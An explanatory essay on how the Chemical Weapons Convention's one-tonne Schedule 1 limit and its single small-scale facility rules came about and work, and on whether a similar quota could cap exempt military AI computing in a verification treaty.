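# The Chemical Weapons Convention's one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals, and whether military AI compute could be capped the same way

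## What the Convention bans, what it permits, and why the comparison with AI arises

The 193 States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) have agreed never to develop, make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own. The treaty opened for signature in Paris in January 1993 and has been in force since 29 April 1997. It has no end date, but a state may leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

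Despite the ban, the Convention deliberately lets each state keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous agents, under inspection, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical attack. This arrangement may be a useful model for a treaty on artificial intelligence. An agreement that opened data centres to inspectors would very likely exempt some military computing, and an unlimited exemption could undermine the agreement. A fixed national quota on exempt computing would be the equivalent of the one-tonne limit. Whether it would work as well depends on how the chemical rules operate, and those rules start from an unusual definition of a weapon.

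### The organisation behind the ban

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Convention. All States Parties sit in its Conference, which elects an Executive Council of 41 members. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, receives states' declarations and sends out inspectors.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared the OPCW with four other security arrangements to draw lessons for AI. One was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under that convention until defectors exposed it. The paper concluded that an AI agreement would probably also need effective verification. But verification doesn't guarantee compliance, as Syria joined the CWC in 2013, accepted inspectors and still used chemical weapons.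 The OPCW's investigators were able to establish the facts, and the other members then suspended some of Syria's rights.

The record on destroying old stocks is better. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) said that eight states had declared 70,493.640 tonnes of weapons in the most serious category and that all of it had been eliminated, the last in the United States in July 2023. The figure covers only what states declared, and in 2024 the Secretariat was still trying to clear up gaps in Syria's declaration. With the declared stockpiles gone, most inspections now take place in industry (200 of the 229 in 2024).

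### A weapon by purpose and quantity

Article II of the OPCW's consolidated text of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. This definition covers chlorine, ammonia and many hospital drugs, so the drafters could not simply list poisons and ban them.

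Under the Convention, a toxic chemical or a precursor (an ingredient for making one) is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose that the treaty does not prohibit. This exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Munitions and dispersal equipment specifically designed to release such chemicals are chemical weapons in their own right, so a shell built to spread sarin is a chemical weapon even when empty.

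A defence laboratory can lawfully hold 50 grams of the nerve agent sarin to test mask filters. If it holds five tonnes, it has a chemical weapon, whatever purpose its records give, because no filter programme could need so much. The Convention also covers chemicals that nobody would think to list as weapons. Water utilities can lawfully buy chlorine in bulk, but chlorine that a soldier releases to choke people is a chemical weapon.

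The 70,493.640 tonnes that the OPCW counts in the destruction programme include 2.913 tonnes of agent that states withdrew from their weapons stocks for permitted purposes, or about 41 grams per tonne. The withdrawn agent's legal status changed although it was chemically the same.

Intention is hard for an outsider to see, but types and quantities are much easier to check. An inspector can weigh a container and ask whether the stated work could use that much. A numerical limit is therefore useful in a treaty whose rules depend on purpose, and negotiators of an AI agreement would want to copy this feature.

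### Why a ban still needs live agent

Article II gives four groups of purposes that the treaty does not prohibit:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protective purposes, meaning those directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare (a toxic rocket fuel, for example);
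- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

For the most dangerous agents a separate part of the treaty narrows this to research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective work.

Of the permitted purposes, protection is the awkward one, because it lets defence ministries hold nerve agent. Laboratories do much of their testing with simulants, which are safer compounds that share some of an agent's physical properties. Methyl salicylate (oil of wintergreen), for example, stands in for mustard gas in tests of whether vapour leaks into a protective suit. But a decontaminant works by breaking the agent's chemical bonds, so the final test has to use the real agent. A detector has to sound below the harmful concentration and stay silent in diesel fumes, and its makers need known concentrations of the real vapour to calibrate it.

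The same difficulty is greater for treatments. Nerve agents disable acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that switches off signals between nerve and muscle. Oxime drugs can free the enzyme, but how well they work depends on the agent, and with soman the damage becomes irreversible within minutes. Good results against sarin are therefore weak evidence that a drug will work against soman.

Some of the listed agents also have peaceful uses. Nitrogen mustard was one of the first chemotherapy drugs, and doctors still prescribe it as a gel for a skin lymphoma. Food laboratories use saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, as a reference standard when they test seafood.

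A state that learns exactly how long its masks hold out against VX, another nerve agent, also learns something about how to defeat masks. No definition of "protective" cleanly separates the two kinds of knowledge, and the Convention's drafters did not rely on one. They allowed the research but limited the amount of agent, because attacking an army takes far more of it than testing equipment does.

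### The three schedules

The Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine how closely the OPCW monitors a chemical, but the treaty text is explicit that they do not define what counts as a weapon. The table gives the main considerations for each list, with examples.

| List | Main considerations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past development or use as a weapon, or high potential for it; little or no permitted use | Sarin, soman, tabun, VX, sulfur mustard, lewisite, ricin, saxitoxin |
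| Schedule 2 | Significant risk as a weapon or precursor; no large commercial production | Amiton, BZ, thiodiglycol (a precursor of mustard gas) |
| Schedule 3 | Past use as a weapon, or a risk as agent or precursor; possible large commercial production | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, phosphorus trichloride |

States can extend the lists. A change that took effect in June 2020 added several families of nerve agents to Schedule 1, including the Novichok type used in the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England.

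The one-tonne limit applies only to Schedule 1 chemicals, for which legitimate demand is tiny. A state that accepts a low limit on sarin gives up almost nothing it wants for purposes other than weapons. Nobody proposed a one-tonne national limit for phosgene, because the plastics industry needs far more than that. AI chips look more like phosgene than sarin because civilian demand for them is large, and this is the first serious reason to doubt the analogy.

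### Measuring computing

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers in the computer's approximate decimal form. Two quantities are easy to confuse. Capacity is a rate, in operations per second (FLOP/s). Work done is a total, in FLOP. The relation is that of a power station's output in kilowatts to the kilowatt-hours on a bill:

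work done (FLOP) = capacity (FLOP/s) × running time (s) × share of capacity actually in use

Because chips differ, analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 accelerator performs about 10^15 FLOP/s using 16-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI. A chip with twice that rate counts as two H100-equivalents. Nvidia's later H200 has more memory but the same arithmetic speed, so it counts as one.

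Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days could do at most 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.5 × 10^25 at an illustrative 40% of capacity. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and models with such capabilities face the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models. A thousand H100s could do as much computation in 1,000 days as ten thousand could in 100, so a limit on the number of chips would not by itself limit the total computation.

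### Why states would leave military sites out

No international agreement yet limits how much computing a state may use for AI. Researchers have outlined agreements that would mostly rely on monitoring hardware. States might agree, for example, not to train models above a certain size, or to train them only under specified safety measures. They would declare their large data centres, and inspectors would check how many accelerators each one held and how they were being used. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) argues that AI arms control, like nuclear disarmament, will fail without means of checking commitments. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that constraints on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited.

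Such plans run into trouble with military computing. An inspector in a defence ministry's data centre might learn where it is, how much it can do, what it is working on and how to disable it. Intelligence agencies process intercepted messages on such machines, and a rival could learn something even from a count of accelerators. Wasil and colleagues found the same tension between inspection and secrecy in older treaties. For example, the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the biological weapons ban, partly out of concern for companies' proprietary information. Wasil and colleagues expect states to allow openness about AI in proportion to the risk they perceive. That may be optimistic, because a government that comes to see AI as decisive in war has more reason to hide its own programme as well as to fear its rival's.

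The likely compromise is an exemption for military and classified computing. But exempt buildings would hold the same kind of chips as inspected ones, so a government could use them to train a forbidden model. If the exemption has no upper limit, the other parties cannot tell how much the agreement constrains anyone. With a fixed quota that they could check, they could at least work out the worst case, though the quota would also have to be small enough to make that worst case tolerable.

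Existing AI law offers no precedent for such a number. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Both define these exemptions by purpose alone and set no limit on quantity. Neither was meant to limit what a state can build, since the EU law regulates products and services and the Council of Europe's treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. An arms control agreement that copied their wording would include the CWC's test of purpose but not its test of quantity, which is the part inspectors can measure.

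### Where talks stood in late November 2026

The United States and China, the two states whose agreement would matter most, are discussing AI but not negotiating limits on it. After a summit in September, they announced a dialogue, due to meet by November, on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to produce a way for each side to notify the other of dangerous incidents, but not comprehensive governance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Days before the two presidents met again in November, the incident channel was still not operational and communication ran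 largely through senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Military AI came up at that meeting, held in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account is vaguer. According to the Xinhua version relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains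 the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. As Bessent described it, the understanding covers human involvement in military decisions and does not limit the amount of military computing.

Proposals for actual limits come from outside government. In October more than two dozen researchers published a plan to stop making chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and to make only chips that run existing models. Two of them explain the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Washington limits China's computing mainly through restrictions it imposes itself. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's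 access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations rent.

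## The one-tonne ceiling

The limit that a compute quota would imitate is in paragraph 2 of Part VI of the Verification Annex, the Convention's long technical supplement. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has the full text. A state may not produce, acquire, retain, transfer or use Schedule 1 chemicals unless it meets four conditions together:

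- It applies the chemicals to research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- It strictly limits their types and quantities to those it can justify for such purposes.
- It never has more than one tonne of them for such purposes at any given time (a holding limit).
- It acquires no more than one tonne for such purposes in any year, adding together production, withdrawals from chemical weapons stocks and transfers from other states (an annual limit).

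Industrial use is not a permitted purpose, so a dye maker may not use even small amounts of a Schedule 1 precursor in its process.

Because quantities must be justified, not every state may hold a full tonne. A state that uses 3 kg of agent a year to test masks and detectors breaks the rule if it stocks 900 kg. But paragraph 2 does not say who judges whether a quantity is justified. The annex is weakest on this point at the single small-scale facility, where it matters most because that is the only site where a state may make these chemicals in quantity. The stated aim of inspection there is to verify that the state has declared its production correctly and that the total does not exceed one tonne. The stated aim includes checking that quantities fit the needs of the declared purpose only at the smaller permitted sites.

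Both numerical limits apply to a state's combined total of Schedule 1 chemicals for all four purposes, whoever in the country holds them. If the defence ministry has 700 kg for protective work, universities, hospitals and drug companies have 300 kg left between them. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine do not have to declare it. Their output still counts, but it would take more than 10,000 of them to make a tonne in a year.

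The limit is based on weight alone. A kilogram of VX counts the same as a kilogram of mustard gas or of a listed precursor. Every state has the same limit, so Iceland may hold as much as the United States. An equal limit spares negotiators an argument about who deserves more, but it works here because no government has a lawful use for much more than a tonne. Governments with large military AI programmes have uses for more computing, and they would probably not accept an equal limit so easily.

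### A year's account

Suppose a state begins the year with 600 kg, makes 500 kg, receives nothing from abroad and uses 300 kg in tests. It has acquired 500 kg, half of what the annual limit allows, and it ends the year with 800 kg, which is under the holding limit. Whether it broke the rules depends on the order in which it worked, because the holding limit applies at every moment:

stock now = opening stock + amount acquired so far − amount used so far

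If P is the amount made so far and U the amount used so far, both in kilograms, the limit requires 600 + P − U ≤ 1,000, or U ≥ P − 400. The state can make its first 400 kg without using any. After that it must use a kilogram for each kilogram it makes, so it must have used at least 100 kg by the time production ends.

| Order of work | Acquired in the year | Highest stock | Closing stock | Holding limit |
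|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 500 kg, then use 300 kg | 500 kg | 1,100 kg | 800 kg | Broken |
| Make 400 kg, use 100 kg, make 100 kg, use 200 kg | 500 kg | 1,000 kg | 800 kg | Met |
| Use 300 kg, then make 500 kg | 500 kg | 800 kg | 800 kg | Met |

The annual total and the closing stock are the same in all three cases, so a year-end summary with only those figures would not reveal the breach. The yearly declaration for the main production site must therefore include the largest quantity stored there at any time.

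Using up agent, for example by testing a decontaminant that breaks it down, frees room under the holding limit but not under the annual limit. A state that has made 500 kg can acquire only another 500 kg that year, however much it uses. Sending agent to another member also frees room under the sender's holding limit, but the receiving state has to add those kilograms to its own annual total.

Each limit alone would leave a gap. With only a holding limit, a state could make 50 kg every week and use it at once, consuming 2.6 tonnes a year without ever holding more than 50 kg. An annual limit alone would let it accumulate ten tonnes in ten years. With both, a state can use at most two tonnes in a single year, and only if it starts with a full tonne and replaces all of it. Over a long period it cannot average much more than one tonne a year. If "any year" means a calendar year, it could acquire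 a tonne in December and another in January, but it would have to dispose of the first before acquiring the second.

Computing does not fit this account neatly, because running an accelerator does not use it up. A state at its holding limit on chips would free no room by using them, and it could keep computing with the same stock until the chips failed. To get the same double protection, negotiators would need to limit both the capacity a state holds (in FLOP/s) and the computing it does each year (in FLOP).

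### How much a tonne is

In its report on 2024, the OPCW stated that eight states had declared a total of 72,304.343 tonnes of Category 1 and 2 chemical weapons. Category 1 covers weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals, and Category 2 covers those based on other toxic chemicals. One tonne is about 0.0014% of that total. If all 193 parties to the convention held one tonne each, their combined stock would be less than 0.3% of it.

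Iraq later declared that it had used about 1,800 tonnes of mustard gas, 600 tonnes of sarin and 140 tonnes of tabun in the 1980s, mostly against Iran. A state that kept to the ceiling could not fight a war like that without first breaking out of the treaty and building new production facilities. It could still kill a great many people, since the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen in the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a few kilograms of impure sarin. The ceiling makes sense as a limit on military capability, but the treaty relies on inspection and national security measures to keep the remaining agent from doing harm.

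Withdrawal from stockpiles let a state keep a little of its existing agent instead of destroying it and making more. All eight possessor states together withdrew only 2.913 tonnes in 26 years. Under the annual limit, any one of them could have withdrawn that much within three years, if it could justify the quantity and used it up fast enough to stay under the holding limit. This suggests that real demand is far below the ceiling, but the evidence is incomplete because the figure leaves out agent that states made or received from others. Unless a state declares a new stockpile, states can now acquire more only through production or transfer.

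### Who proposed one tonne

The idea of limiting lawful agent predates the one-tonne figure. The United States and the Soviet Union held bilateral talks on a chemical weapons ban from 1976 to 1980. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the 1977 rounds, the American negotiator, Adrian Fisher, asked for monitoring of the "production and use of super-toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes". In April 1979 he told his Soviet counterpart that they had made progress on limits for super-toxic chemicals unrelated to chemical warfare. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1979), which reports the meeting, gives no figure.

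The one-tonne limit appears in a Soviet draft of 1982. The USSR sent the draft to the United Nations with its *Letter dated 16 June 1982 from the Minister for Foreign Affairs* (1982), then presented it in July at the multilateral disarmament talks in Geneva. The USSR's *Basic provisions of a convention* (1982) applied to "super-toxic lethal chemicals", a category based on the lethal dose. Each state would keep the amount it acquired annually or had available for all permitted purposes to a minimum, which could never exceed one metric ton. It would concentrate its production at a single specialised facility.

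In February 1983 the United States (1983) submitted its own detailed views, which proposed the same limit with a narrower scope. A state could acquire or have on hand at most one metric ton for protective purposes, and the amount "should be as low as possible". Key precursors would count toward the limit. A single specialised facility would make agent for protective work, and a state could transfer no more than 100 g of such agent in any 12 months. Medical and industrial uses would have no numerical limit.

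Negotiators then worked from a shared draft they called the rolling text. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1989) contains the version from the 1988 session and a short resumed session that winter. That version already has the four conditions of today's paragraph 2 in almost their final words.

| Text | National limit | Purposes that share it | Main production site |
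|---|---|---|---|
| USSR, 1982 | One metric ton, acquired annually or available | All permitted purposes | One, for all permitted purposes |
| United States, 1983 | One metric ton, acquired or on hand | Protective only | One, for protective purposes |
| Conference on Disarmament, February 1989 | One tonne held, one tonne acquired per calendar year | In dispute | One, with a yearly capacity of "[one]" tonne |
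| Treaty | One tonne held, one tonne acquired in any year | Research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective | One, with limits on vessel size, plus smaller permitted sites |

By early 1989 the drafters no longer disputed the amount, but they still disputed which purposes it covered. They put disputed words in square brackets, and the two national limits have "one metric tonne" without brackets but "[permitted] [protective]" for the purposes. One delegation warned that "permitted" would greatly widen the use of chemicals that could serve as weapons. Another wanted the list to name pharmaceutical purposes. In the treaty, the one-tonne limit applies to four named purposes combined. This is narrower than the Soviet proposal, which allowed industrial and agricultural uses, and broader than the American one, which counted only protective work.

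The list of chemicals changed too. The provisional Schedule 1 of February 1989 included BZ, an incapacitating agent that is now in Schedule 2. Saxitoxin, now in Schedule 1, was still among the substances for further discussion. When states added the Novichok families to the schedule in 2020, they did not raise the ceiling. The one-tonne limit now covers more kinds of agent, which is not a problem while states use so little of the allowance.

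### What the record says about the reason

Neither superpower explained the figure in the paper that proposed it. In a 1984 booklet, whose text is available as the Marxists Internet Archive's *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, Moscow justified the single production facility as a way to ensure "the most effective monitoring" but repeated the one-ton limit without giving a reason. The documented reasoning supports keeping the amount as small as possible, but nobody in these papers works out why the smallest practical maximum should be 1,000 kg instead of 200 or 3,000.

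According to the booklet, the Soviet draft took account of the results of the Soviet-American talks. Those talks had covered limits on lawful super-toxic chemicals by 1979, and the two governments proposed the same number within eight months of each other, so they may well have settled on it bilaterally. The 1979 telegram is consistent with this inference but doesn't prove it.

The proposals offer little evidence for the reason that is easy to give in hindsight, that a tonne is more than any protective programme needs and less than an army could use to much effect. The 1989 draft gives some support to the military part of this explanation. It excluded from the definition of a chemical weapons production facility any plant that could make less than "[1,000-2,000]" kg a year, and the treaty settled on one tonne. The negotiators evidently thought that a plant below that size was not a serious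 source of weapons. However, this provision appeared in the drafts after the 1982 proposal, and negotiators could have chosen its threshold to match the ceiling, so it is weak evidence about where the ceiling came from. None of these proposals contains an estimate of how much agent a laboratory programme consumes, and the withdrawal figures that now make a tonne look generous accumulated only after the treaty was in force.

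This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement, because two rivals agreed on a limit without publishing a calculation of its military significance, and the limit has lasted. But it was easy to agree on because it was tiny beside their arsenals, which ran to tens of thousands of tonnes and which both had offered to destroy. A limit on exempt military computing would cover something governments intend to keep using and expanding, and they would want to know what a given quota would let the other side do.

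### The alternatives that negotiators dropped

The drafts contained several ways of making the rules depend more on how dangerous a chemical was, including two that are not in the treaty. One option in the 1989 text would have set the amount for production outside the main site according to the chemical's properties and the purpose of its use. In a footnote, a delegation proposed that nobody should make more than 10 g a year of "ultratoxic" substances. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute, attributes this proposal to the United States and says the substances were probably toxins such as ricin or saxitoxin.

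There was an argument for weighting the limit by toxicity. The 1989 draft set the threshold for super-toxic chemicals at a median lethal dose of 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, given under the skin, and noted that the figures might need a slight adjustment to keep mustard gas in the category. VX kills laboratory animals at about 0.01 to 0.02 mg per kilogram. A tonne of VX therefore contains dozens of times as many lethal doses as a tonne of mustard gas, but the Convention counts them equally. A weighted limit would reflect the danger better, but it would require agreement on a weight for each chemical, and revisions whenever the schedule changed. With a limit by mass, an inspector who knows that a container holds a Schedule 1 chemical only has to weigh the chemical to work out how much of the quota it uses. This measure is crude but tolerable because the ceiling is low, and even a tonne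 of the most toxic nerve agent is small by the standards of past arsenals.

The negotiators also dropped a limit on plant capacity. The 1989 draft capped the main site's capacity at "[one]" tonne a year, measured by a method they had yet to agree. A plant's annual capacity depends on the process, the length of each batch and how many days it runs, and the committee's papers included a separate report on how to define capacity. Bernauer records proposals to limit the reaction vessels to 1, 10 or 100 litres. The treaty limits each vessel to 100 litres and sets no capacity limit for the site. An inspector can measure a vessel in minutes, but the host could dispute the assumptions behind a capacity figure.

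The Convention also left out the 100 g limit on transfers that the United States had suggested. A state may receive up to its full annual tonne from other members if it gives the Technical Secretariat 30 days' notice, but it may not pass the chemicals on to a third state. Another suggestion was that the state should own the main production site, but the Convention only requires the state to approve it.

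### How the single site acquired exceptions

Negotiators disagreed more over the single production site than over the one-tonne limit. The Soviet draft of 1982 would have confined all lawful production, including production for medicine, to one site. The United States objected that this was unrealistic and would interfere too much with civilian industry, above all with drug companies. It wanted to let laboratories elsewhere make small quantities with government approval. Sweden was willing to consider extremely limited laboratory production, but the Socialist Group (the Soviet Union and its allies) opposed any.

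Bernauer dates the change in the Socialist position to 1987 and 1988. The Socialist states first accepted production of the cancer drug nitrogen mustard outside the main site. The talks then moved on to other Schedule 1 chemicals in quantities between 100 g and 10 kg a year at each facility, and Washington and Moscow agreed on these thresholds in spring 1989. Sites in that range would be subject to declarations and inspections much like those for the main site.

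At the end of 1989, delegations still disagreed about laboratories making less than 100 g a year. For protective work, they disputed whether a state could have one such laboratory, up to 20, or an unspecified number, and whether it could have any if it also ran a main site. The United States saw no need for international checks on laboratories this small. The Socialist Group and the non-aligned states wanted more intrusive verification than the West did, although the Soviet Union did not ask for systematic inspection but wanted every such laboratory declared and approved. Bernauer attributes the division partly to where the research took place. In Western countries, private companies and universities did much of it and feared losing commercial secrets, while in most Socialist and non-aligned countries the government controlled it.

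As Washington wanted, the treaty lets these small laboratories work without declarations or inspections, but this exemption doesn't cover protective work. According to Bernauer, by the end of 1989 the negotiators had dropped a proposal to let states make more than 100 g a year for protective purposes outside the main site. They revived it before the treaty was finished, and a state may now make up to 10 kg a year, or 1% of the national ceiling, for protective purposes at one additional facility.

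## One small production site and its exceptions

A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must generally make them all at one site, which the Convention calls the single small-scale facility (SSSF). This gives inspectors one main place to watch. Paragraphs 8 to 12 of Part VI, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, define the facility and list the exceptions.

The rule restricts where a state may make Schedule 1 chemicals, but not where it may use them. A single small-scale facility (SSSF) may ship agent to other laboratories in the country, so a defence ministry can make sarin in one building and test masks with it in another. A state that makes none of these chemicals doesn't need an SSSF and may still import them within the one-tonne limits.

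### Limits on the equipment

Three rules apply to the SSSF's reaction vessels, the containers in which the chemicals react:

- The production lines must not be set up for continuous operation.
- No vessel may be larger than 100 litres.
- All the vessels larger than 5 litres may have a combined volume of at most 500 litres.

A site with four 100-litre vessels and four 20-litre vessels has 480 litres and complies. Adding a 25-litre vessel would bring it to 505 litres, over the 500-litre limit on combined volume. The site can add any number of 5-litre flasks, because vessels of that size don't count. Inspectors therefore don't have to tally laboratory glassware, but the site's actual total can exceed 500 litres.

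The limits on vessel size would achieve little without the treaty's ban on continuous production lines. In batch production, workers fill a vessel, wait for the reaction to finish, and then empty and clean the vessel before starting again. In continuous production, ingredients flow in while product flows out, and the line can run for long periods without stopping. A small continuous reactor can therefore make far more than its volume suggests.

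The vessel limits replaced the one-tonne cap on yearly capacity in the 1989 draft. Technical experts from both Cold War blocs had already tried to define capacity in 1987, and the Conference on Disarmament printed one of their formulas:

capacity per year = (quantity produced ÷ hours of production) × hours available per year × number of production units

Suppose a site with one production unit made 20 kg in 100 hours and could run for 6,000 hours a year. Its capacity would be 1,200 kg, over the draft's limit, although it had made only 20 kg. If the host argued that the site could run for only 4,000 hours, the same production record would give a capacity of 800 kg, under the limit. The experts left the number of available hours open.

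They concluded that this type of definition was unsuitable for the single site and that negotiators should look for another way to limit it. They did not explain why, but for a different group of chemicals they warned that the formula might overstate capacity where production was limited. They suggested using it only above five tonnes a year, which is five times the most an SSSF can lawfully make.

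The change also made inspectors' first visit easier. Under the 1989 draft, they would have had to verify that the site could not make quantities "[significantly]" above a tonne in a year, and the drafters had not agreed on the bracketed word. Under the treaty, they verify that the vessels are within the limits.

### Why the treaty limits both vessels and mass

A site's yearly output is the number of batches it runs multiplied by the amount it makes per batch. The vessel limits restrict the amount per batch, but the treaty doesn't restrict the number of batches. A busy site could therefore exceed a tonne using lawful vessels, so the treaty needs the mass limit as well.

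The drafters may have seen this. The Convention requires states to declare their chemical weapons production facilities and to destroy or convert them. Its definition of such a facility excludes plants with a capacity below a tonne a year, and separately excludes the SSSF. The second exclusion would be unnecessary if every SSSF had a capacity below a tonne, although it could be a precaution.

The mass limit has a different weakness, because it applies to a site's production over a whole year, which inspectors have to reconstruct largely from records that may be false. Inspectors can check equipment directly, and a 150-litre vessel in use is a breach no matter how much agent the site made in it. If a state falsifies the records of a site with lawful vessels, it can hide only as much agent as those vessels could have made in the time available.

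The vessel limits also slow a state that decides to turn its SSSF into a weapons plant. To make agent on the scale of past wars, it would need larger vessels or continuous lines. It must notify the OPCW of planned changes to the declared site at least 180 days in advance, so installing the equipment secretly would break the treaty before the state made any extra agent. If it instead ran its lawful vessels day and night, its output would be limited by how fast its staff could fill and empty them.

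This protection applies only to the declared site. A government that meant to cheat would probably prefer a plant that inspectors did not know about, and the volume of the vessels at the SSSF does not constrain such a plant.

An agreement on AI could limit equipment by counting accelerators, but it could not easily copy the ban on continuous operation. Data centres are designed to run day and night, and chips, unlike reaction vessels, don't need to be emptied and cleaned between runs. A government could run lightly used chips harder, and inspectors who only counted the chips would not notice.

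### The exceptions

Paragraphs 10 to 12 allow production at three kinds of site besides the SSSF. The table sets out the rules for each.

| Site | Permitted purposes | Yearly production limit | Number per state | Vessel limits | Declared and open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSSF | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | One tonne, shared with all other sources | One | Yes | Yes |
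| Protective facility | Protective | 10 kg | One | No | Yes |
| Research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g, up to 10 kg per site | No fixed number | No | Yes |
| Small laboratory | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g per site | No fixed number | No | No |

The thresholds fall by a factor of 100 at each step, from a tonne to 10 kg to 100 g. The state must approve the protective facility and every research, medical or pharmaceutical facility that makes more than 100 g. Paragraph 12 does not require it to approve or declare laboratories that make less than 100 g, so the OPCW has an incomplete view of Schedule 1 production.

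For research and medicine, the 10 kg limit applies to each site, and the treaty sets no maximum number of sites per state. A hundred sites could lawfully make a tonne between them, but no more, because their output counts towards the national ceiling. An AI agreement that exempted small military installations individually would also need a national limit. Otherwise, a government could split a large cluster into many small ones that each qualified for the exemption.

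The rules for protective work are stricter. The 100 g exemption does not cover it, so a state can make agent for protective purposes only at its SSSF and its protective facility. A university that tests detectors for the defence ministry may not make even a gram of sarin for the tests and has to obtain it from one of those two sites or from abroad. The same university could make a gram of sarin in its own laboratory, without declaring it, to study how the agent affects nerves.

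The label a state gives the work therefore determines whether the OPCW is told about it, and some work fits more than one label. Research on an antidote to nerve agents is medical, but it is also directly related to protection against chemical weapons. Paragraphs 10 to 12 contain no rule for choosing between the two labels. The 100 g limit at least keeps the consequences of a lenient label small at any one laboratory.

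The equipment rules, too, apply only to the SSSF. Paragraph 9 does not limit the size of vessels at a site with a 10 kg limit. The 1989 papers included, in brackets, a check that a research or medical site did not have the capacity to make significantly more than 10 kg a year, but the treaty has no such check. Inspectors at these sites have to rely on the declared quantities and on whether they fit the stated purpose. An undetected breach could therefore be large relative to the site's limit, although it would have to reach a hundred times that limit to match the national ceiling.

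### How many sites exist

States have declared very few of these facilities. The OPCW's *Guidelines for the Number, Intensity, Duration, Timing and Mode of Inspections* (2012), a decision by the member states, counted 27 of them in 22 states: eight SSSFs, 17 protective facilities and two for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

A state may have only one SSSF and one protective facility. Of the 22 states, eight had an SSSF and 17 had a protective facility, so at least three had both and 14 had no SSSF. Together, the 19 smaller sites could lawfully make 190 kg a year, less than a fifth of what a single SSSF may make.

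Most states with declared production evidently need no more than 10 kg a year from each site, perhaps with some imports. Like the small withdrawals from old weapons stocks, this is evidence that the one-tonne limit is generous. It is not conclusive, because the count covers only the number of sites, not how much each one makes. The eight states with an SSSF may have chosen one because they needed more than 10 kg, or because they wanted the option of making more.

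The total has hardly changed since. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) gives 26 facilities in 23 states at the end of 2018, and the OPCW counted 28 in 24 states at the end of 2024. These later totals do not separate SSSFs from the other kinds of facility.

The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) names 24 states that by the end of March had declared their 2026 plans for Schedule 1 facilities. They include the United States, China, India, Iran, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom, as well as smaller states such as Singapore, Slovakia and Serbia. Germany is not on the list, and neither is Russia, which once declared the largest stockpile of chemical weapons. Both declared Schedule 1 transfers for 2024, so a state can evidently send or receive these chemicals without a declared site of its own.

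Only about one member in eight has a site to declare, and most of those states probably have just one. Military computing is much less concentrated. Armed forces run computers at headquarters, bases and intelligence centres and on ships, and some of that computing has to be done near its users. If a rule confined exempt computing to one building, an enemy would also know which building to destroy. Governments could accept that risk for chemicals because losing its SSSF would do little to a state's ability to fight, but they would find it much harder to accept for computers they rely on in war.

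### Closing one site and opening another

OPCW inspectors visited 38 different Schedule 1 facilities between the Convention taking effect and the end of 2018. States were declaring only 26 by then, so at least 12 had closed or dropped out of the system. A state that moves its work to a new building could have two SSSFs for a time, and the Verification Annex has no separate procedure to prevent this.

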